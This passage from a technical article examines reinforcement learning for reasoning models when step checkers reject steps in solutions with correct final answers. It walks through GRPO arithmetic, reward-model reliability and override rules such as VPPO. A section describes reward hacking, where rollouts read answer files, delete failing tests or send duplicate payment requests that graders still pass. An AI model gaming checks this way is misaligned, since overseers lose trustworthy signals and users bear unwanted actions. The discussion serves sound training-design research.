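# Letting verified final answers override step-level rejections in training

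## Step checkers, final checks and what happens when they disagree

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a problem, grading the attempt with a scoring procedure, and updating the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Multi-step problems, such as those in mathematics and programming, allow two kinds of grading. A final check tests only the end result, such as whether an answer matches a known one, a program passes its unit tests, or a formal proof compiles. A step checker is a model or program that scores each reasoning step, and research papers usually call it a process reward model (PRM). The two may disagree when a step checker rejects a step in a solution whose final answer is right. Whoever runs the training then has to decide whether to still penalise the model for that step.

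Most training for mathematical reasoning now relies on the final check. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the dominant recipe in the field and attributes its appeal to its not needing hand-labeled data. Researchers add step checkers because one verdict at the end of a long solution gives little information about the individual steps.

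### One algebra problem, from rollouts to an update

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave their human labellers a short problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that is enough to follow the whole procedure. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The answer is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5.

Training starts by sampling a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, from the current model. Suppose it produces these four (invented for illustration):

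| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 6x − 14 | x = 14 |
| B | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 6x − 7 | x = 7 |
| C | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 6x + 14 | x = 14 |
| D | the fraction is 2k/5k | 5k = 3(2k) − 7 | k = 7 | 2k = 14 |

Rollout A is a clean solution. B fails to multiply the 7 by 2 and gets the wrong answer. C makes a sign error in its third step, which should lead to −14, but then drops the minus sign, so the two mistakes cancel. D has no mistakes but sets up the problem in a less common way.

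A final check gives A, C and D a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and now in wide use, turns those rewards into advantages. An advantage is the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a rollout, relative to other attempts at the same problem:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

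Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. In the example, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A, C and D each receive about +0.58 and B receives −1.73.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two restraints that keep the change small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy.

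C and A get exactly the same push. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) warns that this kind of training can reinforce shortcuts that keep accuracy up without improving the reasoning. It also notes that when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, about two thirds of groups of eight provide no signal.

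The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single correct rollout has an advantage of about +7.9, compared with +1 for each correct rollout in an evenly split group. Training therefore reinforces a lone success on a hard problem very strongly, whether it came from sound reasoning or luck.

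GRPO can also use step scores. In a second version from *DeepSeekMath*, a step checker scores every step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose a checker scores accepted steps 1 and rejected steps 0, and it rejects the third step of B, the last two steps of C and, mistakenly, the first two steps of D. The opening step then has an advantage of +2.70 in A, +0.54 in B and −1.62 in both C and D. A, B and C open with the same line, so their opening advantages differ only because rejecting a later step lowers the advantage of the steps before it. Because the final answer plays no part in the calculation, B's opening step has a higher advantage than D's, even though B gets the answer wrong and D is valid throughout.

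### The two things a step score can mean

What a rejection means depends on the labels used to train the checker. Human labels usually record whether a step is valid. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a technically valid but unhelpful step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to identify the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

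Other checkers learn from sampled continuations. Their scores estimate a prefix success rate, which is the share of fresh continuations from a partial solution that reach the correct answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined the quality of a step this way to avoid needing human labels. A model finished each partial solution eight times. The "soft" label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and the "hard" label counts a step as good if at least one does.

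The name "process reward model" is used for both kinds (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026, footnote). In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) think this confusion causes practical problems. In their view, a checker should judge the current step, and a model that predicts future success is a value model. On a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, their checker trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples had an average F1 score of 56.5 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for one trained on 860,000 samples with continuation-based labels.

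Whether a right final answer contradicts a rejection depends on what the rejection means. If it means "this step is invalid", a right answer does not contradict it. C still reaches the right answer, 14, even though its third step is wrong. If it means "solutions that begin like this usually fail", a right answer is evidence against it, though only one observation. A valid step can also get a low score of this second kind. The opening of D would get one if the model being sampled tended to go wrong after introducing k.

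### Four cases

Crossing the two verdicts gives four cases.

| | All steps accepted | At least one step rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Agreement (A) | Conflict (C and D) |
| **Answer wrong** | Conflict: the checker missed a mistake | Agreement (B) |

When the final answer is wrong but the checker has accepted every step, the checker must have missed an error, because a solution whose steps are all valid cannot end in a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues used this by sending their labellers mostly solutions that their current checker rated highly despite a wrong final answer.

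A right answer with a rejected step doesn't support that inference. The solution may contain an invalid step that didn't affect the answer, like the sign error in C, or the checker may have rejected a valid step, like the unusual set-up in D. A training program that receives only the two verdicts can't distinguish C from D, yet most people would want to discourage the sign error and leave the unusual set-up alone. The choice of training rule determines how such solutions are treated.

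All of this assumes the final check is correct, but final checks make mistakes too. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested answer-checking programs by rewriting known correct answers in equivalent forms. One program rejected 4.8% of them. Another made no wrong judgments but returned no verdict on 12.7%. A wrong rejection moves a good solution into the bottom row of the table, where the final check would not override a mistaken step rejection.

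### Why researchers began to score steps

One motive for step labels was to locate errors. Lightman and colleagues observe that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the solution first went wrong. The other motive was to reward reasoning that people endorse, rather than any process that yields right answers, in the hope that the reasoning would also stay readable. Uesato and colleagues add the AI safety argument that a system rewarded for each action on its merits has less to gain from tampering with how people later judge the results.

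Their study, from DeepMind, was the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured reasoning errors only among solutions with correct final answers. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that he goes out "6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12 for two days.

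Uesato and colleagues reduced the rate of such reasoning errors to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%. The model that reached 3.4% was trained with a reward model that had learned only from final answers, so step labels don't explain the fall. Its counterpart trained on human step labels reached 3.8%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. The 14.0% also came from a different and larger model, Google's PaLM-540B, without any fine-tuning. Comparing the study's own models is fairer. A model that started from only five worked examples and was trained directly on final-answer correctness had a reasoning error rate of 12.4%, even with a reward model picking the best of 96 samples. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions, with the same kind of selection, gave 4.4%. Final-answer error differed much less, at 16.6% and 14.8%.

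The answer-trained reward model seems to have succeeded by learning to judge steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step was easier to learn than working out the answer, and they caution that this may hold only in domains where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have since found right answers reached through bad steps in far stronger systems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, they attribute between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers of the frontier models they tested to invalid shortcuts.

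Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They then used a step checker to choose among many sampled solutions to each test problem, and its choices were correct on 78.2% of the problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, its choices were correct on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

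These results concern the selection of finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so their experiments do not show what happens when a rejection feeds back into a model's weights. Their labels also provide little evidence about cases where a step is rejected but the final answer is right, since only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached a correct answer. Later work has replaced much of the human labelling with automatic methods. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this change, including the use of formal verification tools, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses training on final-answer labels alone.

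### Three responses to the conflict

The step-scored version of GRPO **lets the rejection stand**, which penalizes both C and D. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) is milder. A wrong answer earns zero, and a right answer earns a reward that depends on the quality of its steps, so a flaw lowers the reward without making the solution worth less than a failure. In either version, the model may learn the checker's mistakes. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on GSM8K with a step reward that compared each calculation with a reference solution, a rule that would mark down a valid alternative like D. Training on steps alone gave the best accuracy, 63.7% against 53.8% for training on answers alone. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% for the answer-trained model. That is hard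 to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes the step-trained solutions as more valid. The sample is too small to settle much, but it suggests that rewarding steps doesn't guarantee good ones.

**Letting the answer prevail.** An override is a training rule that cancels the penalty for a rejected step when the final check passes. A rescued step is a rejected step that escapes its penalty this way. In the method of Agrawal and colleagues, the step checker is used only when every rollout in the group has failed. For the four rollouts above, the final check alone would determine the credit, and C and D would both receive +0.58, which is right for D but also rewards the sign error in C.

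**Letting the checker abstain.** When the step checker abstains, it withholds its verdict and neither raises nor lowers the reward for the step. To do this, it needs a measure of its own reliability. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a checker that outputs both an estimated prefix success rate and a number for how far to trust that estimate. They used it to choose among finished solutions and to decide where to sample more, not to train the model that writes the solutions. In training, abstention could in principle treat C and D differently when the checker has rejected both, which neither of the other responses does. The checker would need to have high confidence about the sign error and low confidence about the unfamiliar set-up. If it is confidently wrong about D, it won't abstain, and D will still receive the penalty.

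## What a correct answer shows about a rejected step

A correct answer after a rejected step has four possible explanations. The step may have been valid. It may have been invalid but harmless, because the argument for the answer did not depend on it. The model may have made a real mistake and then corrected it. Or the reasoning may have failed and the model reached the right answer by luck. An override cancels the penalty in all four cases, but the justification for this is strong only in the first.

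The fraction problem that rollouts A to D attempted can illustrate each case. Rollout D, with its unusual set-up, is valid. A solution with a harmless error would find x = 14 correctly but also call the denominator, 35, a prime number. A solution with a corrected error would write 5x = 6x − 7, get x = 7, substitute it back, find that 7/14 is not 2/5 and redo the line. Rollout C reaches the right answer by luck, because its two mistakes cancel.

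*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a model reaching a correct answer by luck. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and either too heavy or too light. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will identify the counterfeit. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the second side will usually go down whichever coin is fake. Everything the model deduces from that weighing is unsupported, yet it ends with the correct answer, 2. Its scheme doesn't rest on either of the arguments that prove this answer. One weighing is not enough because it has only three possible outcomes and there are four coins. Two are enough because weighing 1 + 2 against 3, then 2 + 3 against 5, gives a different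 pattern of results for each possible counterfeit.

Cancelling the penalty for the remark about 35 lets only a small falsehood pass. The corrected mistake is a bigger problem, because when only the final check determines credit, training makes both the mistake and its correction more likely.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, counted such cases in the work of strong models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. In eight of the 24, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly corrected it. Seven other errors were in side claims, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the requested answer.

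Only two solutions were lucky. Part of one question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency also falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many eigenvalues of a physical system lie below 14. The model argued that two of them were exactly equal. They are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. About 16% of the correct solutions were flawed and about 1% were lucky. These percentages are based on small counts, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

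Any such count depends on the labelling rule. Yeadon and colleagues count a false statement as an error even in a line of attack that the model later abandons, but they do not count a missing justification. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *HARD2VERIFY*, a benchmark of 1,860 hand-labelled steps from competition mathematics. They mark a step wrong if it lacks sufficient support or derives from an earlier mistake. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole proof, from recoverable ones such as a slip of notation. They did so because the first error in a model's proof is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. A checker trained only to find the first error would reject many solutions for faults that a trainer might forgive.

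### How likely a rejected solution is to be flawed

The weight that a rejection deserves depends on three rates. Among solutions with a correct final answer, let f be the share that are flawed, s the share of flawed ones that the step checker rejects, and u the share of sound ones that it rejects by mistake. Out of N correct solutions, the checker rejects fsN flawed ones and (1 − f)uN sound ones. The chance that a rejected, correct solution is flawed is therefore

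fs / (fs + (1 − f)u)

Ye and colleagues supply a value for f. They took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, and had Claude judge the reasoning. It found flaws in 26.28% of the solutions with correct answers. Suppose a step checker rejects 60% of the flawed ones. The result then depends on how often it rejects sound ones:

| Sound solutions rejected (u) | Chance that a rejected, correct solution is flawed |
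|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 21% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% |

By the same formula, the odds that a rejected solution is flawed are f/(1 − f) multiplied by s/u. With f at 26.28%, the first factor is about 0.36, so the checker has to reject flawed solutions at about 2.8 times the rate it rejects sound ones before a rejection is more likely right than wrong. If it rejects both at the same rate, the chance of a flaw stays at 26% after a rejection.

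Ye and colleagues also report how well a real step checker sorted these solutions. Their method, PROF, filters rollouts by step score before training. Dropping the worst-scored half of the correct solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, which they present as evidence that the filter works. Dropping half at random would have removed 50%, so the scores helped modestly. Of every 1,000 correct solutions, about 263 are flawed, and 173 of those fall in the dropped half. We can calculate from these figures that the other 327 of the 500 dropped solutions, about 65%, are sound. Dropping a sound solution only wastes it, but a rule that penalised every solution in that half would punish sound reasoning about two times in three.

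In the physics study, all three rates needed for the same calculation come from one experiment. Yeadon and colleagues gave the solutions to eight language models acting as step checkers, without the reference answers. On average, the checkers rejected 34.5% of the sound solutions and about 52% of the flawed-but-correct ones. With f at 16%, only about 22% of their rejections of solutions with correct answers were of flawed ones. The checkers varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 92% of the sound solutions, so its rejections are almost useless. Claude Fable 5 rejected 3.9%, and even if it caught only a third of the flawed solutions, about 61% of its rejections would be right.

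If a trainer accepts harmless and repaired errors and wants to catch only lucky solutions, the checker's rejections are much less likely to be right. On the physics questions, f would fall to about 1%. If a checker caught every lucky solution and rejected 10% of the others, about 12% of its rejections would be right.

The share f also changes with the problems. Let α be the chance that an attempt is sound and ε the chance that an unsound attempt lands on the right answer anyway. If sound attempts always succeed, then

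f = ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α))

When ε is 10%, f is about 1% for a model that reasons soundly nine times in ten and 83% for one that does so one time in fifty. Ren and colleagues saw a similar rise in practice, with invalid shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. GRPO gives its largest advantages to lone successes on hard problems, which are the successes most likely to be flawed.

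### When the step checker can see the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found fewer solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers than Ye and colleagues did, and report that such solutions are extremely rare on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Differences in the models and the difficulty of the problems may explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues also used a different judging method, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. A judge that has the right answer may be less strict about the reasoning that leads to it.

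An experiment by Yeadon and colleagues suggests that this effect can be large. They took 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and told seven checkers that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The checkers flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a checker working without an answer had located the first error exactly. When given the false answer, the same checker passed the solution in 55% of those cases.

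The formula assumes that s and u describe a checker's own reading of the steps. If the checker sees that the answer is right, its verdict already reflects some of the evidence from the final check, so an override counts that evidence twice. Trainers can avoid this by hiding the reference answer from the step checker.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested something close to an override. Checkers judged each solution blind, then saw the true answer and could revise their judgment. They withdrew their rejections of sound solutions at a rate 41 percentage points higher than checkers that only got a second look. For rejections of flawed solutions with correct final answers, the difference was 19 points. Learning the answer therefore removed a larger share of the mistaken rejections than of the justified ones, though it removed some of both.

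### Valid steps that checkers reject

The best-described wrongful rejections involve something the writer left out or took for granted. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an agent that tries to write out each step of a proof in full and accepts the proof only if it succeeds for every step. On 21 research-level proofs with expert verdicts, it rejected all 10 invalid ones, two of which had passed a simpler check of the whole text, but failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those three assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists assume this by convention, but the general definition does not guarantee it, and the agent would not add the assumption.

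The agent's stopping rule helps explain such failures. The agent marks a step as flawed only when it can point to a specific problem, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and leaves open any step it cannot complete. But after five consecutive rounds without progress, it rejects the proof. It can therefore reject a proof because it failed to confirm a step, which is much weaker evidence against the proof than a discovered error. Proofs in ordinary language are prone to this outcome because, as Sun notes, they omit routine algebra and elementary deductions to stay readable.

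Other wrongful rejections are more trivial. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution that gives a rectangle's length as 4 yards and its width as 5. The checker, Qwen3-8B, rejected the step because of which side was labeled the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the checker often leans towards a verdict before it has examined the step. They recorded the checker's internal activations at the paragraph break just before it discussed a step, then subtracted the average for errors it went on to accept from the average for errors it went on to reject. Adding this difference to the activations made the checker stricter, and a similar adjustment built from sound solutions made it more lenient. The stricter checker tended to catch more errors but accept fewer sound solutions. A developer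 can therefore partly control strictness, and changing it usually moves s and u together.

Kong and colleagues measured both rates for frontier models on 888 proofs that experts had graded. The last column of the table below shows the formula's result for each pair of rates, with f set to 26.28%. These results are only illustrative, because that f comes from a much weaker model and the proofs had no separate final answer to check.

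| Model acting as checker | Valid proofs rejected (u) | Invalid proofs rejected (s) | Chance that a rejected solution is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% | 41% |

GPT-5.5 ties for first among eleven entries on the benchmark's measure of simple accept-or-reject verdicts, which balances the two rates, and Claude Opus 4.8 comes last. But Claude Opus 4.8's rejections are the most trustworthy in the table, because it so rarely rejects a valid proof. A trainer deciding when to override a rejection needs the ratio of s to u, which a single benchmark score may not reflect.

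Many step checkers are too lenient. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker checkers mark nearly every step of a hard solution as correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to training data, in which correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even within solutions that fail. But even with a lenient checker, training can penalize sound steps if it compares scores. The step-scored version of GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a valid step that scores 0.90 among steps that mostly score 0.95 still gets a negative value. PROF's filter also ranks by relative score, so it always picks out a worst half, even when all the scores are high.

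Longer solutions are more likely to have a valid step rejected. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in about a third of sound 20-step solutions. Repeated checking can have the same effect. Kong and colleagues run their checker eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if it passes every time. This catches errors that a single check would miss, but it also makes a valid proof more likely to be rejected.

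### Unconventional methods

A common argument for overrides is that step checkers penalise original solutions. Ye and colleagues plausibly argue that developers usually train step checkers in advance, so the checkers often misjudge the unusual solutions a model produces on difficult problems during later training. Sun's three failures fit this account, since the agent made errors involving conventions its underlying model had not learned.

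There are few direct measurements of whether valid but unusual steps are more likely to be rejected than valid familiar ones. Ren and colleagues were careful not to define an alternative method as a shortcut, and allowed for several legitimate approaches to each problem. Their panel of model judges still flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had approved, but this figure combines familiar and unusual methods. Kong and colleagues designed their checker to handle proofs that depart from the reference solution, but the acceptance rates in their main results also combine the two, so neither result can be used to compare them.

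The missing number could matter a great deal, because an audit that reports only the average u can hide a checker's failure on unusual solutions. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of sound solutions that use familiar methods and 60% of those that use unusual ones, and that one sound solution in ten is unusual. The average u is then 10.5%. With s at 60% and f at 26.28%, the checker's rejections are right about 67% of the time overall. But among unusual solutions it rejects flawed and sound ones equally often, so a rejection there gives no information about whether the solution is sound.

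### What a passed final check establishes

So far we have assumed that the final answer is correct. In practice, a trainer knows only that the rollout passed a check, and passing some checks is very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Answers from a short list are easy to guess. Wang and colleagues studied models that compare two responses, write a critique of each and choose the better one. With two options, a blind guess is right half the time. Typically, 20 to 30% of a model's correct choices came with a flawed critique, and for one 7-billion-parameter model 44% did. Developers of mathematics training sets often remove multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. The reference answer may also be wrong, in which case a solution that reproduces it would pass. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from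 Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically unsound.

Partial tests are a larger problem. Programming tasks often come with a few public example tests, which a program can pass while failing on other inputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much a pass is worth for two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B:

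| Task set | Check | Passing outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs that fail the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 20–21% | 91% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 24–26% | 88–89% |
| TACO | Public tests | 65–67% | 83–88% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and constraint checks | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model checks itself | 44–46% | 9–13% |

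Xu and colleagues call such checks one-sided. Failing a public test proves that a program is wrong, but passing shows only that it works on the cases tried. On TACO, the public tests catch more than 80% of wrong programs, yet about two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong, because the models write far more wrong programs than right ones.

One-sided checks change the earlier calculation. Every wrong program has a flaw somewhere, so f is at least 65% among programs that pass TACO's public tests. The weak checker from the first table, with s at 60% and u at 40%, was right in only 35% of its rejections there, but it would be right in at least 73% of its rejections of these programs. A weaker final check therefore gives less reason to override a rejection.

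An override relies on passes, but a one-sided check is reliable only when an output fails. NOPO, a training method from Xu and colleagues, instead lowers the probability of outputs that fail and gives no direct reward to those that pass. It scales each penalty by the share of attempts in the group that passed, so a group with no passes has no effect on training. Across the five task sets, the smaller model solved an average of 46.9% of problems within 16 attempts before training. GRPO, which rewards passes, raised this to 48.9%, and NOPO raised it to 52.9%.

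### Formal proofs

When a proof assistant such as Lean checks a finished proof, it verifies every inference, so a proof that compiles contains no invalid step. Here f is zero, and any rejection that alleges an invalid inference is wrongful. Rejecting a step as a needless detour could still be fair. People also have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard technique provides, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She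 said its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out its approach. Its central construction was a recursive code unlike those familiar in the field. The proof also has a Lean version.

Pandit and colleagues' standard gives no credit for appealing to a result without proper justification, so a step checker that followed it would have good grounds to reject parts of that paper. Those rejections would not be evidence against the theorem, because the Lean version establishes it. But Lean checked only the formal proof, and the paper is a separate text that may contain misstatements or gaps. A trainer who rewards formal proofs can safely override any rejection for invalidity when the proof compiles. Doing the same for written proofs that have a formal counterpart would be risky, since a model could learn to write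 badly explained or incorrect prose alongside valid code.

Formal versions are also not always available. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the same release, marks which results have one and repeats the repository's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Someone still has to read the steps of any result without a formal version.

### Invalid inferences and forbidden actions

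A step checker may also reject a step because the model did something it was not allowed to do, such as opening a file containing the expected answers, deleting a failing test or sending an unwanted payment request. A correct answer is evidence about whether an inference was sound, but it doesn't make a forbidden action acceptable.

A correct final answer can even raise the probability that a rollout broke the rules. Suppose that 5% of rollouts read the answer file and always pass, while the rest solve the problem honestly 10% of the time. About 34% of passing rollouts have then read the file, compared with 5% of all rollouts. Letting a pass override rejections for reading the file would remove the penalty in the cases where cheating worked.

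Final checks often miss unwanted actions because they test only for the requested result. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the automatic graders of two benchmarks for software agents. He added an unrequested change to correct runs and checked whether the graders still passed them. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a shared dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sent one of them twice also passed. AppWorld's tests accepted duplicates like this in all six tasks built from two templates, and WorkArena's form grader, called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. When Abrich instead left out requested work or entered wrong values, he confirmed no wrongly passed runs. He designed the edits after reading the graders' code, so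 the counts do not show how often agents make such mistakes.

At least three published methods train on a set of tasks that includes the dinner payments and compute rewards from AppWorld's tests. Under those methods, the duplicate request gets full reward. A step checker that rejected this fourth request would be right, and an override would cancel the only penalty for it.

Some rejections object to a step's method even though its logic is sound. Ren and colleagues describe a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model estimated the size of the primes, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues class this as an invalid shortcut, because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. The inference is still sound, because a whole number has only one factorisation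 into primes, so a matching product settles the answer. The rejection justifies a penalty only if the task rules out numerical search, and in that case the penalty should apply even when the answer is correct.

A single step score doesn't show a training program whether the checker rejected a step for a faulty inference or for breaking a rule. If the checker labeled each rejection with its reason, the override could apply only to faulty inferences. When an agent acts on real records, a separate test can check directly for unwanted changes. Abrich added one line to the tests for each faulty AppWorld template, requiring the exact number of new records. The revised tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

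## Training rules that let a correct answer override a rejection

An override can be full or partial. Under a full override, a rejection has no effect on a rollout with a correct final answer. Under a partial override, a rejection lowers a correct rollout's reward, but every correct rollout still earns more than every wrong one. Training can make a correct rollout less likely under a partial override, because GRPO and similar algorithms compare each rollout's reward with its group's average, and a rejection can lower the reward below that average.

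GRPO with only a final-answer check fully protects correct rollouts from step-level rejections, because it has no step checker. The methods in this section are designed to benefit from step scores without losing too much of that protection.

A new group of four rollouts shows how the methods differ. Each rollout has five steps of equal length, and the checker gives each accepted step a score of 1 and each rejected step a score of 0.

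| Rollout | Final answer | Scores of steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Contested | Right | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Late error | Wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Early error | Wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With only a final-answer check, GRPO gives each of the two correct rollouts an advantage of +1 and each of the two wrong ones −1. The third step of the contested rollout may be valid or flawed.

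The simplest way to fully override a rejection is to write the exception into the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this for a single problem whose answer is 117. A solution ending in 117 gets a base reward of 1.0 whatever its process score. One ending in 118, a known near miss, gets 0.6, and any other solution gets its process score. This protects correct solutions whose steps were rejected, but a wrong solution with a perfect process score would get as much reward as a correct one.

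### Crediting the steps before the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, avoid that problem by giving wrong rollouts only part credit. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), runs the step checker only on rollouts with wrong answers. The checker's one task is to find the first wrong step, and the steps before it earn a credit of α, which is less than the 1 that a correct rollout earns. Each token t starts with a value:

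- Aₜ = 1 if the final answer is right
- Aₜ = α if the answer is wrong and the token comes before the first error
- Aₜ = 0 otherwise

VPPO computes the token's advantage by subtracting the group mean from Aₜ, without dividing by the standard deviation. The group mean is the average of the rollouts' mean token values.

Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5. In the example, the late-error rollout has three valid steps out of five, so it averages 0.3, and the group mean is (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0)/4 = 0.575. The contested rollout gets +0.425 on every token, the same as the clean one. The late-error rollout gets −0.075 on its first three steps and −0.575 on its last two, and the early-error rollout gets −0.575 throughout.

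VPPO therefore removes most of the penalty on the three valid steps but doesn't reward them. These steps would get a positive advantage only if the group mean were below α, which happens on problems the model usually fails. For the one instruction-tuned model they trained, Liu and colleagues set negative advantages on these steps to zero.

They had reason to think that failed rollouts contain usable material. Among 3,000 wrong rollouts from training, 88% began with at least one valid step, and on average the first error came after 34% of the steps. They then restarted the model from these valid beginnings on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On eight questions, the model had failed in all 32 full attempts but succeeded from at least one of the beginnings. The reverse happened on one question. But the comparison is uneven because each beginning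 got 32 continuations, so a question with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 further tries.

A checker used this way can make mistakes without doing much harm. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on 1,700 wrong solutions with known first errors. It found the exact step in 63.2% of them, placed the error too early in 25.0% and found no error in 4.5%. Placing the error too early denies some valid steps partial credit, so they are treated about as they would be under a final check alone. When the checker finds no error, VPPO gives no credit. Only the remaining 7.3%, where the checker placed the error too late, led to credit for invalid steps.

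Liu and colleagues trained three models on problems from the MATH dataset and averaged their accuracy over eight benchmarks:

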